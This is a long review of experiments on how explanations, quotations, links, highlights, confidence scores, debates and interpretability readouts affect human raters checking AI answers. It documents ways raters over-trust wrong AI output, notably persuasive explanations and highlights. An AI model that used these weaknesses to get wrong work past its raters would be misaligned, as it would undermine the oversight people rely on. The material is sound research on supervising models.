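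It is harder to say how much of the last step is due to the quotations. The 84.5 per cent comes from a separate, later run with 264 people, open to everyone who had taken part before, while the unassisted figure comes from the first wave, when raters had less practice. In a later wave, with practised raters in both groups, quotations brought no significant benefit. The team also chose the 62 per cent threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the results, which tends to make results look better than they are. The gain from sending uncertain items to people appeared in each wave, so it looks more reliable than the further gain from assisting those people.

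A display can't help raters catch mistakes in sentences that are never routed to them. The AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it kept, while about 43 errors remained among the 280 sent to raters. Roughly three-quarters of the remaining mistakes were therefore ones the AI made confidently.

The choice of display also depends on which sentences are routed to people. A verdict that is wrong 40 per cent of the time is a bad one to adopt. Some other displays worked better than quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident, but the AI alone was more accurate than assisted people on those sentences.

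### Passages against explanations

An earlier experiment found a similar trade-off with a weaker model. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, recruited 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which people use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players. One group saw only the claim. A second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved by a search program, nearly 1,900 words in all. A third saw the claim with a short explanation, including a verdict, that ChatGPT had written from the same paragraphs. A fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation, and a fifth saw opposing explanations. ChatGPT's verdict was right on 78 per cent of the claims.

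| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Overall, people were almost as accurate with passages (73 per cent) as with explanations (74 per cent), and explanations took well under half the time. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were right only 35 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

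Compared with passages, the explanation raises accuracy by 8 points when ChatGPT is right and lowers it by 19 points when ChatGPT is wrong. If these figures held at other error rates, explanations would give higher accuracy than passages when the AI was right more than about 70 per cent of the time, but raters would still miss more of its mistakes.

Using the saved time for extra raters would not help either. Suppose three people judge each claim independently and the majority decides. On claims where ChatGPT is wrong, if each person is right 35 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 28 per cent of the time. With passages, each person is right 54 per cent of the time and the majority is right 56 per cent of the time.

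Adding the passages to the explanation did not solve the problem. People shown both spent as long as the passages-only group, so they probably read the passages, yet they did no better on ChatGPT's mistakes and perhaps worse. With 16 people in each group and only about four or five such mistakes per person, the figures for those mistakes are rough. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict inside it, which Jain and colleagues later tried to do.

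Some wrong explanations contained contradictions that revealed the error. One claim, written as a joking rhyme, was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, but its explanation matched the claim, stating that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. In about 41 per cent of the cases where people with only an explanation overruled a wrong one, they had noticed a contradiction like this. People who also had the passages relied mainly on those.

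### Sources that people open

A larger experiment confirmed that explanations and sources have different effects. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an AI called Theta, and each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones. An answer could come with an explanation, three links to web pages, both or neither.

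| What came with the answer | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with any answer, right or wrong. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong unaided, so wrong answers shown without explanations or links looked more plausible than right ones. People were still poor at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had links. Their sensitivity to the difference (d', where 0 is chance) was only about 0.15 with links alone, the highest of the four displays.

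One reason is that people rarely opened the links. They opened them on 22 to 28 per cent of the answers that had any, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the answer was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but didn't open them. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, so a link can persuade people who don't open it. All the links in this experiment led to real and relevant pages.

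As in the Hughes example, an explanation can contain evidence against its own answer. Theta wrongly answered "yes" to the Brazil question, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million of South America's 430 million, or roughly half. People still agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 per cent when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

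Putting the evidence on the same screen makes people much more likely to look at it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Two evidence documents sat behind boxes beside each verdict, and people had up to five minutes per claim. Sixty-four per cent opened both documents for every claim, and three people opened none.

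One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. They used the AI's wrong verdicts 39.5, 32.1 and 35.5 per cent of the time respectively, but these differences could be due to chance. In all three groups d' was about 1.0. Explanations did not clearly increase over-reliance, in contrast to the results of Kim and colleagues. Explanations did reduce how much evidence people read. Without them, 83 per cent of the group opened all the evidence, compared with 55 and 57 per cent of the other two groups.

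The explanations may have done less harm because participants could easily access evidence, but Warren and colleagues had no group without evidence to test this. Their participants could also avoid making a judgment more easily than most raters can, because the alternative to using the AI's verdict was to "do more research", which committed them to nothing. The researchers introduced this choice because people in a pilot who were asked to judge the claims themselves often read the evidence and ignored the AI.

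The researchers had removed the names of the sources from the documents in the window, so participants tried to guess how reliable each document was from its language and format. Some trusted a document more because it contained statistics, although they couldn't tell where the numbers came from. Raters need to see who published a quotation as well as its text.

### Highlights

Highlights can make checking faster by showing where a fact in the answer came from. In *HoT*, short for "highlighted chain of thought", Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to repeat each question with tags around its key facts, then tag the same facts in the answer. Software turned the tags into matching colours, so a reader could trace a number in the model's written-out steps (its chain of thought) back to the question.

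The team took 120 responses to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions, half of them correct, and made a second version of each without the tags. Then 63 students each checked ten responses, either all highlighted or all plain, with at most two minutes per response. Because the wording was the same in both versions, this tests a single display feature more cleanly than most of the layout studies do.

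| | Highlighted | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47.3 s | 62.4 s |
| Correct when the model was right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Correct when the model was wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students took about 25 per cent less time with highlights, but accepted 45 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 28 per cent without them. The highlights made students somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (d' fell from about 1.4 to 1.1) and more inclined to accept answers in general.

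Students varied a great deal. If the two groups were about the same size, the 17-point loss on wrong answers is hard to attribute to chance, but the six-point gain on right answers could well be due to chance.

Nguyen and colleagues note that models are usually right more than half the time, so highlights could still raise overall accuracy. On their figures, highlights do so when the model is right on more than about 75 per cent of questions. If the model were right on 90 per cent, overall accuracy would be 81.5 per cent with highlights and 78.2 per cent without. A company that measured only speed and accuracy would adopt highlights, and its raters would then accept over 50 per cent more wrong answers.

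The bathroom problem, in which the model uses the width's 10 tiles for the length as well, suggests how a highlight could mislead. The highlight would link the "10" in the length calculation to the "10" in the question. This helps raters who follow the link and check which side the number belongs to, but it may reassure those who notice only that the number appears in the question, even though the highlight doesn't show that it is the right number to use.

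### Suggested verdicts and confidence scores

Showing raters a model's verdicts can change the overall mix of labels as well as individual ratings. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled text for subjective tasks, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and the overall mix of labels moved towards the model's.

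For subjective tasks, no answer key shows whether that movement was an improvement. This becomes a serious problem if a developer then uses the labels to test the same kind of model, because the model's answers will match labels it helped to produce. On some categories, using the assisted labels raised a model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by as much as 0.56, which a developer could mistake for an improvement in the model.

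A confidence score might help raters decide when to doubt a verdict, but only if it is higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones among the items they see. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the score was good at identifying the 280 difficult sentences. Within that set, however, every score lay between 50 and 62 per cent, so the scores could do little to show which verdicts were wrong. Raters who saw the verdicts with these low scores still relied too much on the verdicts.

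People respond to confidence scores. In a study by Warren and colleagues, participants used 62.6 per cent of the verdicts shown with high certainty and 46.5 per cent of those shown with low certainty. The researchers had chosen the claims so that the AI was wrong equally often at both levels, so following the score could not help anyone pick out the right verdicts. Because there were only four claims at each level, some of the gap may come from the claims themselves.

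Raters may also misunderstand what a score measures. In that study, the AI judged a claim about windmills false with "31% certainty". The researchers had calculated this score from how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible words of its verdict, so it does not translate directly into a chance of being right. A rater who read it as a 31 per cent chance that the verdict was right could conclude that the claim was more likely true than false. Jain and colleagues told their raters that they could read the percentage as the likelihood of a correct verdict, which was reasonable because their score tracked accuracy fairly well.

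A rater's own confidence is not a safe replacement. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people were more confident when an answer came with an explanation, links or both, even if the answer was wrong. Si and colleagues found that people with retrieved passages were more confident than those with only explanations, whether or not they judged correctly. A team that rechecks only the ratings its raters feel unsure about would miss many of these mistakes.

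### Real evidence with a wrong reading

Software can confirm that a quotation is genuine, but the quotation may still not support the conclusion. *Grounded but Misleading* (An, Ng and colleagues, 2026) studied this with explanations of scam messages. One message says that the reader's bank account has been suspended and asks them to update their details immediately. An explanation can cite the suspension and the urgent request as signs of a scam, or cite the same words as part of a routine fraud-prevention procedure.

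The team prompted GPT-5.2 to write both kinds of explanation for messages that a detector had correctly marked as risky. Twenty-eight people then rated the explanations from 1 to 5. Among explanations that cited the detector's evidence, those that gave a harmless reading averaged 3.00 for helpfulness, while those that warned of a scam averaged 4.27. Their scores for how well they were grounded in the message were much closer, at 3.66 and 3.89.

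So people asked only whether an explanation cited its evidence would have had little reason to mark down the misleading ones. The study is small, and the true difference in grounding could be anywhere from almost a full point to slightly in the other direction. The two kinds of explanation also covered different messages.

The lower helpfulness scores are less reassuring than they look. The rating scale measured how well the explanation helped the user understand why the message was risky, so its wording revealed that the message was risky. An and colleagues did not ask people to decide whether a message was a scam, so we cannot tell from the study how many would have believed the harmless reading.

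To check a citation, a rater must therefore find the words in the source and then decide whether they support the claim. Evidence-only assistance omits the AI's interpretation and leaves that decision to the rater, but the AI still chooses the evidence. If the strawberry report had shown only the page with 58.8 mg, it would have quoted the page accurately, but the rater would not have known about the lower range.

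Evidence can be unintentionally incomplete. Si and colleagues retrieved ten passages for each claim, but the passages contained everything needed to settle the claim in only 81.5 per cent of cases. ChatGPT's verdicts were 67.6 per cent accurate when something was missing, compared with 80.4 per cent when nothing was. People who read the passages were also less accurate when something was missing.

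## Arguments for and against an answer

A justification that argues only for the model's answer is weak evidence that the answer is right, because a model can usually write one for a wrong answer too. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often the model can argue convincingly for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose it can do so for 90 of 100 right answers and 80 of 100 wrong ones. A rater who thought an answer had a 50 per cent chance of being right should, after reading a convincing case for it, raise that estimate only to 90 ÷ 170, or 53 per cent.

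A one-sided case changes many people's minds. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. In each of 448 sessions, a person judged a claim, questioned an AI adviser over three rounds and then judged it again. The researchers told the adviser, GPT-4o, which side to argue, and that side was correct about half the time. The table's percentages are calculated from the paper's counts.

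| Person agreed with the adviser's side | Adviser argued for the right verdict | Adviser argued for the wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Before the session | 62% | 39% |
| After the session | 84% | 63% |

Agreement rose by just over 20 points in both columns. People became hardly any better at telling which side was right (d' went from about 0.6 to 0.7), but much more willing to accept whatever the adviser argued (c went from about 0 to −0.7). In 140 sessions, the adviser argued against a person's correct initial verdict, and only 49 per cent of those sessions ended with the right verdict.

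### One wrong answer argued four ways

In the bathroom problem, the floor is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long, so its area is 50 square feet, but the model answers 25. A supporting explanation might read:

> Ten 6-inch tiles make 60 inches, or 5 feet. A floor measuring 5 feet by 5 feet covers 25 square feet.

The arithmetic is right, and nothing in the explanation reminds the rater that the question gives a second number of tiles. A two-sided explanation gives arguments both for and against the answer:

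> The answer may be right because ten 6-inch tiles make 5 feet, and 5 × 5 = 25. It may be wrong because it treats the floor as a square, while the question gives a different number of tiles for each side.

A critique leaves out the case for the answer and says what is wrong with it:

> The length is wrong. The question gives 20 tiles along the length, which makes 10 feet, so the area is 5 × 10 = 50 square feet.

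In a debate, one model argues for 25 and another for 50, and each can reply to the other. The first might cite the ten tiles, and the second might answer that there are 20 along the length. If the first then claims that 20 is the total for two rows, the second can quote the question, which leaves the rater with only one phrase to check.

These objections are useful because they are true and specific. A model asked to object to the right answer, 50, could still say that the answer ignores the grout between the tiles, and a rater who took this seriously would flag a correct answer as wrong. Objections can also be so general that they would fit almost any answer. In an example from Palod and colleagues, the model solves an integral correctly. The case against its answer lists possible errors, such as a slip in one step that would have led to a different option, but doesn't show that the model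 made any of them.

### Does the two-sided form improve judgement?

In that study, five groups of 25 high-school graduates judged answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a supporting explanation that a second model wrote afterwards, and a two-sided explanation by that model. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

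| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Supporting explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
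| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

(The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates. Slightly different figures elsewhere in the paper give a d' of 0.19 for the answer alone and 0.58 for the trace.)

People's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d', was just as high with the full trace as with the two-sided explanation. These figures don't support Palod and colleagues' claim that the two-sided explanation is "the only condition that genuinely improves" this ability. The two-sided explanation, the summary and the trace all led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than they did with the answer alone, though the trace reduced acceptance of wrong answers by only 0.2 points. Palod and colleagues credit only the two-sided explanation with doing both. On problems that people said they could not solve,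 accuracy was slightly higher with the trace than with the two-sided explanation (58.9 against 56.7 per cent), and false trust was slightly lower (43.9 against 45.9 per cent).

The two formats differed mainly in how willing people were to accept an answer. People accepted 64.5 per cent of all answers when they read the trace, and 57.3 per cent when they read the two-sided explanation or had no justification. If the model were right nine times in ten and people behaved the same way, their accuracy would be 72 per cent with the trace and 66 per cent with the two-sided explanation, although they would still accept more of the wrong answers with the trace.

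All of this is tentative because each condition has only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. Even the gap in d' between the trace and the answer alone could be due to chance. The two-sided explanation could also be twice as long as the supporting one, because it had up to 250 words for each side.

The two-sided explanation had one advantage over the trace, which was that people were right more often when they found it helpful. When they said it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, 64.0 per cent of their verdicts were right, compared with 50.9 per cent when they said it had not. With traces, people were right less often when they found them helpful.

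### Both arguments, then a conversation

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) also let people question the model. In their first study, 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model was an early version of GPT (GPT-3.5 in most of the paper, GPT-4 in one place). When the researchers had asked it the questions directly, it had answered three of each participant's four correctly. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

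All participants first guessed an answer. Half then read the model's argument for each of the two answers, and after that everyone could chat with the model before deciding. Those who had read the arguments were right 73 per cent of the time and the others 69 per cent, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.43). Neither group beat the 75 per cent they could have scored by always adopting the model's original answer.

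The arguments did seem to help on the questions the model had got wrong (p < 0.001), although Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance. Those questions were only a quarter of the total, so even a large gain on them would barely raise the overall score.

It is less clear that the arguments made people more discerning. Over the conversation, the odds people gave the model's answer rose on average about fivefold among those who had not read the arguments and about threefold among those who had. The arguments did not significantly widen the gap between how far people moved towards right answers and towards wrong ones. So people may simply have become more cautious, as with the two-sided explanations, although the study found no matching loss of accuracy where the model was right.

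The model's inconsistency also complicates the result. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was originally wrong. In 20 of those, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, so the participant could succeed just by believing it. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. A model that gave consistent but false answers would leave them fewer contradictions to find.

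#### What raters already know

A 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging. People who chatted with a model answered hard questions better than either the model or people did alone, and the researchers thought that cross-examining the model might have helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about factual questions and found that people sent more messages when they ended up wrong (5.6 on average) than when they ended up right (4.5). In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6. Hard questions probably lead to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that questioning the model made their answers worse. But it fits a simple strategy of answering the question yourself if you know the answer and otherwise accepting the model's.

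A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without evaluating any argument. Suppose there are 100 questions with two options each. The person knows 20 of the answers and guesses the rest, for an expected score of 60, and the model gets 70 per cent right on any group of questions. With this strategy, the expected score is 20 + 56 = 76, compared with 70 for the model alone. The advantage shrinks as models learn more of what people know. The reanalysis found no such pattern in a reading-comprehension task, so people may have done something different there.

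In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 people more time and access to the web. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then researched it for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points that GPT-4 suggested they look into, which didn't help (73 per cent correct with the list, 74 per cent without). Both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that finding any source that supported one of the model's claims made people more confident in its conclusion. Ten people who never saw the model's answers also scored 73 per cent. Most raters have to see the answer they are judging, so a case against it may have to change a belief they have already formed.

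### Two opposing reports

Jain and colleagues tested a much longer two-sided format in their fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind. One group of raters saw two reports on each sentence, one concluding that it was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Each report had its own search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts.

These raters were right 64.9 per cent of the time, compared with 67.3 per cent for raters without assistance. The difference was not statistically significant, either overall or when the researchers separated the sentences where the AI's own verdict was right from those where it was wrong. The data are compatible with the opposing reports changing accuracy by anything from a loss of about nine percentage points to a gain of about three.

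A single full report made raters over-rely on the AI. Adding a report arguing the opposite removed that effect, but also removed the benefit raters got from the first report when the AI was right. The quotations should still have been useful, but raters did significantly better with one set of quotations and no arguments than with both reports.

Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the reports, which together were twice as long as any other display. The researchers had also not trained the model to argue for a side. The choice of sentences may have mattered too, because the AI was unsure about all of them and the two cases may often have looked equally good.

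### Critiques and debates

Researchers proposed critiques and debates as ways to supervise models that have more knowledge than their judges. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, in the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. According to Jain and colleagues' summary of the early results, OpenAI's CriticGPT (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that debate helped human judges more than a single adviser did, in a setting where the debaters could read a text that the judges could not.

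Rahman and colleagues also ran debates on their COVID-19 claims. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides with references, and the judge could question either. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent over the debates but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with the single adviser.

This ten-point lead depends on the adviser being wrong half the time. People reached the right verdict in 84 per cent of sessions when the adviser argued for it and in 37 per cent when the adviser argued against it. If they responded in the same way to an adviser that was right three times in four, they would be right 72 per cent of the time, slightly more often than with debate. They would still accept 63 per cent of its wrong verdicts, whereas people who judged debates chose the wrong side 30 per cent of the time. Recchia and colleagues raised a related objection in 2025, writing that they knew of no method that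 had worked better with human judges than having a modern leading model argue for the answer it would itself give.

A newer experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), has the same limitation, because its single adviser also argued for an assigned side. It had 507 participants in five conditions. Each participant chose between two statements about science or technology, for example that the supercomputer Frontier was the first public machine to reach a billion billion calculations per second, or that it reached only a much lower milestone. In the main debate condition, participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again.

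Accuracy in the debate condition rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028). With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. But the debate group started well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be due to a starting score that was low by chance. Its final score, from about 92 people, is not clearly better than guessing.

Two other groups provide better evidence, because they also read a debate before discussing it. After reading the debate, one group's accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent and the other's from 50.5 to 54.3 per cent. Across all three groups, about 324 people, accuracy rose from 48 to 59 per cent, a modest gain but unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison with the single adviser is less certain, since only about 80 people had one.

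Confidence was a better sign of accuracy here than in many of the experiments on explanations. In Carro and colleagues' pooled results, people were right 61 per cent of the time overall after a debate, and 74 per cent of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

Discussing the debate in groups of two to four for up to ten minutes did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. Combining their separate verdicts in a vote, with more weight for more confident people, gave 65.3 per cent. A developer with several raters per debate could therefore skip the discussion and use a confidence-weighted vote.

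## Readouts of a model's internals

The arguments, summaries and reasoning traces in the experiments so far are all text that a model wrote for a reader. Interpretability outputs come from measurements of the model while it works, so they could give raters information that the model's own account leaves out, such as a hint that the model used but never mentioned. But a person or another program must interpret the raw measurements before raters can use them, and the interpretation can be wrong.

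The measurements are long lists of numbers, called activations, which each layer of a language model produces for each piece of text it processes. A single number in the list often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second, smaller network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + b

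Here x is the activation, each d is a fixed pattern, each f is the strength of that pattern in this piece of text, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate sum but penalises using many patterns at once, so typically fewer than 1 per cent of the strengths are above zero. Each pattern, with its strength, is called a feature, and researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied an autoencoder for Google's open model Gemma-2-9B that rewrites lists of 3,584 numbers using 16,384 features.

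### Examples, heatmaps, labels and graphs

| Readout | How researchers make it | Question it can answer | How a rater could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | Run the model on many texts or images and keep some on which the feature is active | What does this feature respond to? | Try new inputs, including near misses |
| Heatmap | Estimate how much each part of an input affects a feature or an answer | Which part of this input mattered? | Remove the marked part and see whether the output changes |
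| Feature label | Have a language model read the activating examples and write a phrase | What does this feature respond to, in a few words? | Compare the label with the examples |
| Feature graph | Estimate how much each active feature contributes to others and to the output | Which intermediate concepts led to this output? | Suppress or amplify some features and see whether the output changes |

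A rater can compare a label with its examples just by reading. The other checks need software that can rerun the model.

If a feature's activating examples contain "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", it probably has to do with mathematics. If they contain "freind", "adress" and "recieve", the pattern is misspelling, and the words' meanings are irrelevant. Similar inputs that don't activate the feature can narrow the interpretation. In *ConceptViz* (2025), a user looking for features about superheroes found one that was active for entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not for Hercules, so "heroes" would have been a poor name for it.

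A heatmap marks the parts of an input that affected the model's response, whether or not they support the answer. It looks like the highlights that mark supporting facts. A common way to make a heatmap for an image is to repeatedly cover random parts of the image and record how the model's response changes.

Labels are the quickest of the four to read. One language model writes a label, and another usually uses it to predict which passages activate the feature. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the label's score.

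The boxes in a feature graph stand for features inside the model, whereas a diagram of reasoning steps shows claims the model wrote. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the small model Gemma-2-2B completes with "Austin". After software discards all but the most influential features, the graph still has 42. Someone must then group those with similar meanings, for example into a "Texas" group, which can take researchers one to two hours per graph. Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini do this for about 5 cents on small graphs and 60 cents on large ones.

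The researchers tested this on 100 similar questions that require the model to go from a city to its state or country, and then to the capital. The automatic grouping found the intermediate place in 97 of them. The probability of the right answer fell when the researchers switched that group off and rose when they doubled its strength. This is good evidence that the group helps produce the answer. However, these are simple questions with a known intermediate step. On arithmetic, the automatic groups were too coarse to show how the model worked.

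#### A faithful readout of a wrong answer

The same experiment shows why a readout may do little to help raters verify an answer. Patel and colleagues also switched the groups off and on for questions that the model had got wrong, and the probability of the right answer moved in the same way. So the right intermediate place can be active inside a model that still gives the wrong capital. A rater who sees "Dallas → Texas" in a graph learns something about how the model works but still has to know, or look up, whether Austin is the capital.

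A graph can still expose a bad answer if it shows the model using something irrelevant, like the coloured patch outside the lung on a CT scan. Readouts also suit questions about causes, which come up in monitoring. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses graphs to estimate which paragraph of a developer's standing instructions most affected a reply. In every case, a request aimed at a particular paragraph gave that paragraph a larger share of the estimated effect than a neutral request did. A rater investigating an odd reply could use these graphs to find the instruction behind it, though the test involved no human readers.

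### Locating and naming features in images

The best evidence on whether people can interpret features comes from image models. In early experiments, people saw images that strongly activated part of a model and images that barely activated it. They then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. Borowski and colleagues (2021) used this test to compare real photographs with synthetic images generated to activate that part as strongly as possible. People chose correctly more often with the photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) extended the test to nine models and found that more capable models were not necessarily easier to interpret.

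Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this test. They replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the feature. People should then have scored 50 per cent, but they scored 60.0 per cent for one model and 53.6 per cent for another, because they could still use the weakly activating images to rule out an answer. For example, if those images show corn, the feature is not a corn detector. Subtracting these baselines reversed the two models' ranking. The first had beaten the second by 83 to 80 per cent in the earlier work, but it was 23 points above its baseline, compared with about 26 for the second.

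In their replacement test, people can't answer by ruling out a wrong option. Each person saw a synthetic visualisation of a feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph it was active. Some people then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Others described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers 377 people and about 13,400 responses.

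The table gives median scores for features from six models. A locating score of 50 means the click landed on a spot with average activity. The researchers used another AI model to score how well each description matched the photographs, and unrelated pairs averaged 0.19.

| Model | Locating | Fit of description | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
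| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People could locate features from every model much better than chance. They were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, even though they were worst at locating those features and agreed on them least. Confidence correlated only loosely (0.34) with how well a description fitted. Colin and colleagues show some features that people named confidently but wrongly, and others they named well without much confidence. A rater who feels sure what a feature means may therefore be wrong.

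If all nine photographs for a feature show stingrays, "stingray" is the obvious name, but Colin and colleagues think "stingray's bulging eyes" describes one such feature better. Without the heatmaps, a person would be unlikely to notice this. Features active in a small area were also easier to locate and name than features spread across the whole image.

The naming scores are less certain than the locating scores because they rely on an AI model's judgement of fit, not on the truth about what a feature represents. The locating scores depend on the heatmaps being right. When the researchers rescored the clicks using heatmaps from a different method, scores fell by 6 to 14 points, though the broad order of the models stayed the same. Since everyone saw all three kinds of hint together, the study can't show which of them helped.

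### How accurate a heatmap has to be

Developers usually compare heatmap methods by faithfulness, using automatic scores. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether more faithful heatmaps improve people's understanding.

In the study, 200 people saw wavy lines, each 200 points long, that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each line had a 30-point stretch with an added peak (class A) or valley (class B). The rest had natural peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to find the stretch that mattered. The heatmap showed only where the stretch was, so people then had to look at its shape.

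Each person saw heatmaps of only one of four quality levels. The best heatmaps overlapped fully with the correct stretch, and the others were shifted sideways so that 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the marked area was correct. All looked equally convincing. People predicted how the AI would classify 20 lines with feedback and then 20 more without it. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

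| Overlap with the right stretch | People | Correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy, so a heatmap that was off by only nine points out of 200 (the 70 per cent condition) was almost useless. Making it worse did not reduce accuracy further. The result for the 85 per cent condition is unclear, because accuracy could be anywhere from 15 percentage points lower than with perfect heatmaps to 2 percentage points higher.

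Even perfect heatmaps helped only some people. Of the 51 who saw them, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly, while many of the rest stayed near chance. Twelve of those 23 named the AI's rule correctly, nine named a wrong one and two named none. The other 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without working out the rule, or may have found the rule hard to put into words. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured areas and not the line underneath.

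People could not reliably tell when a heatmap had not helped them. With perfect heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With the two worst kinds, 40 and 37 per cent agreed, although hardly any of them could name the pattern.

Baer and colleagues gave everyone a heatmap, so the study doesn't show how well people would have done without one. The simulated AI was also always right. A rater would most want a heatmap when a model has used a bad rule, such as recognising an illness from a mark on the edge of the scan. A faithful heatmap would highlight the mark, but the rater would still have to realise the mark was irrelevant. Baer and colleagues propose testing this by varying the accuracy of the AI and the heatmap separately.

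### When the label is wrong

Labels add a source of error that examples don't have, because a language model writes them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found this problem when they trained models to describe their own features in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. An AI judge scored how similar the new descriptions were to automatic labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features. A person then examined 100 cases in which the judge had scored the similarity as zero.

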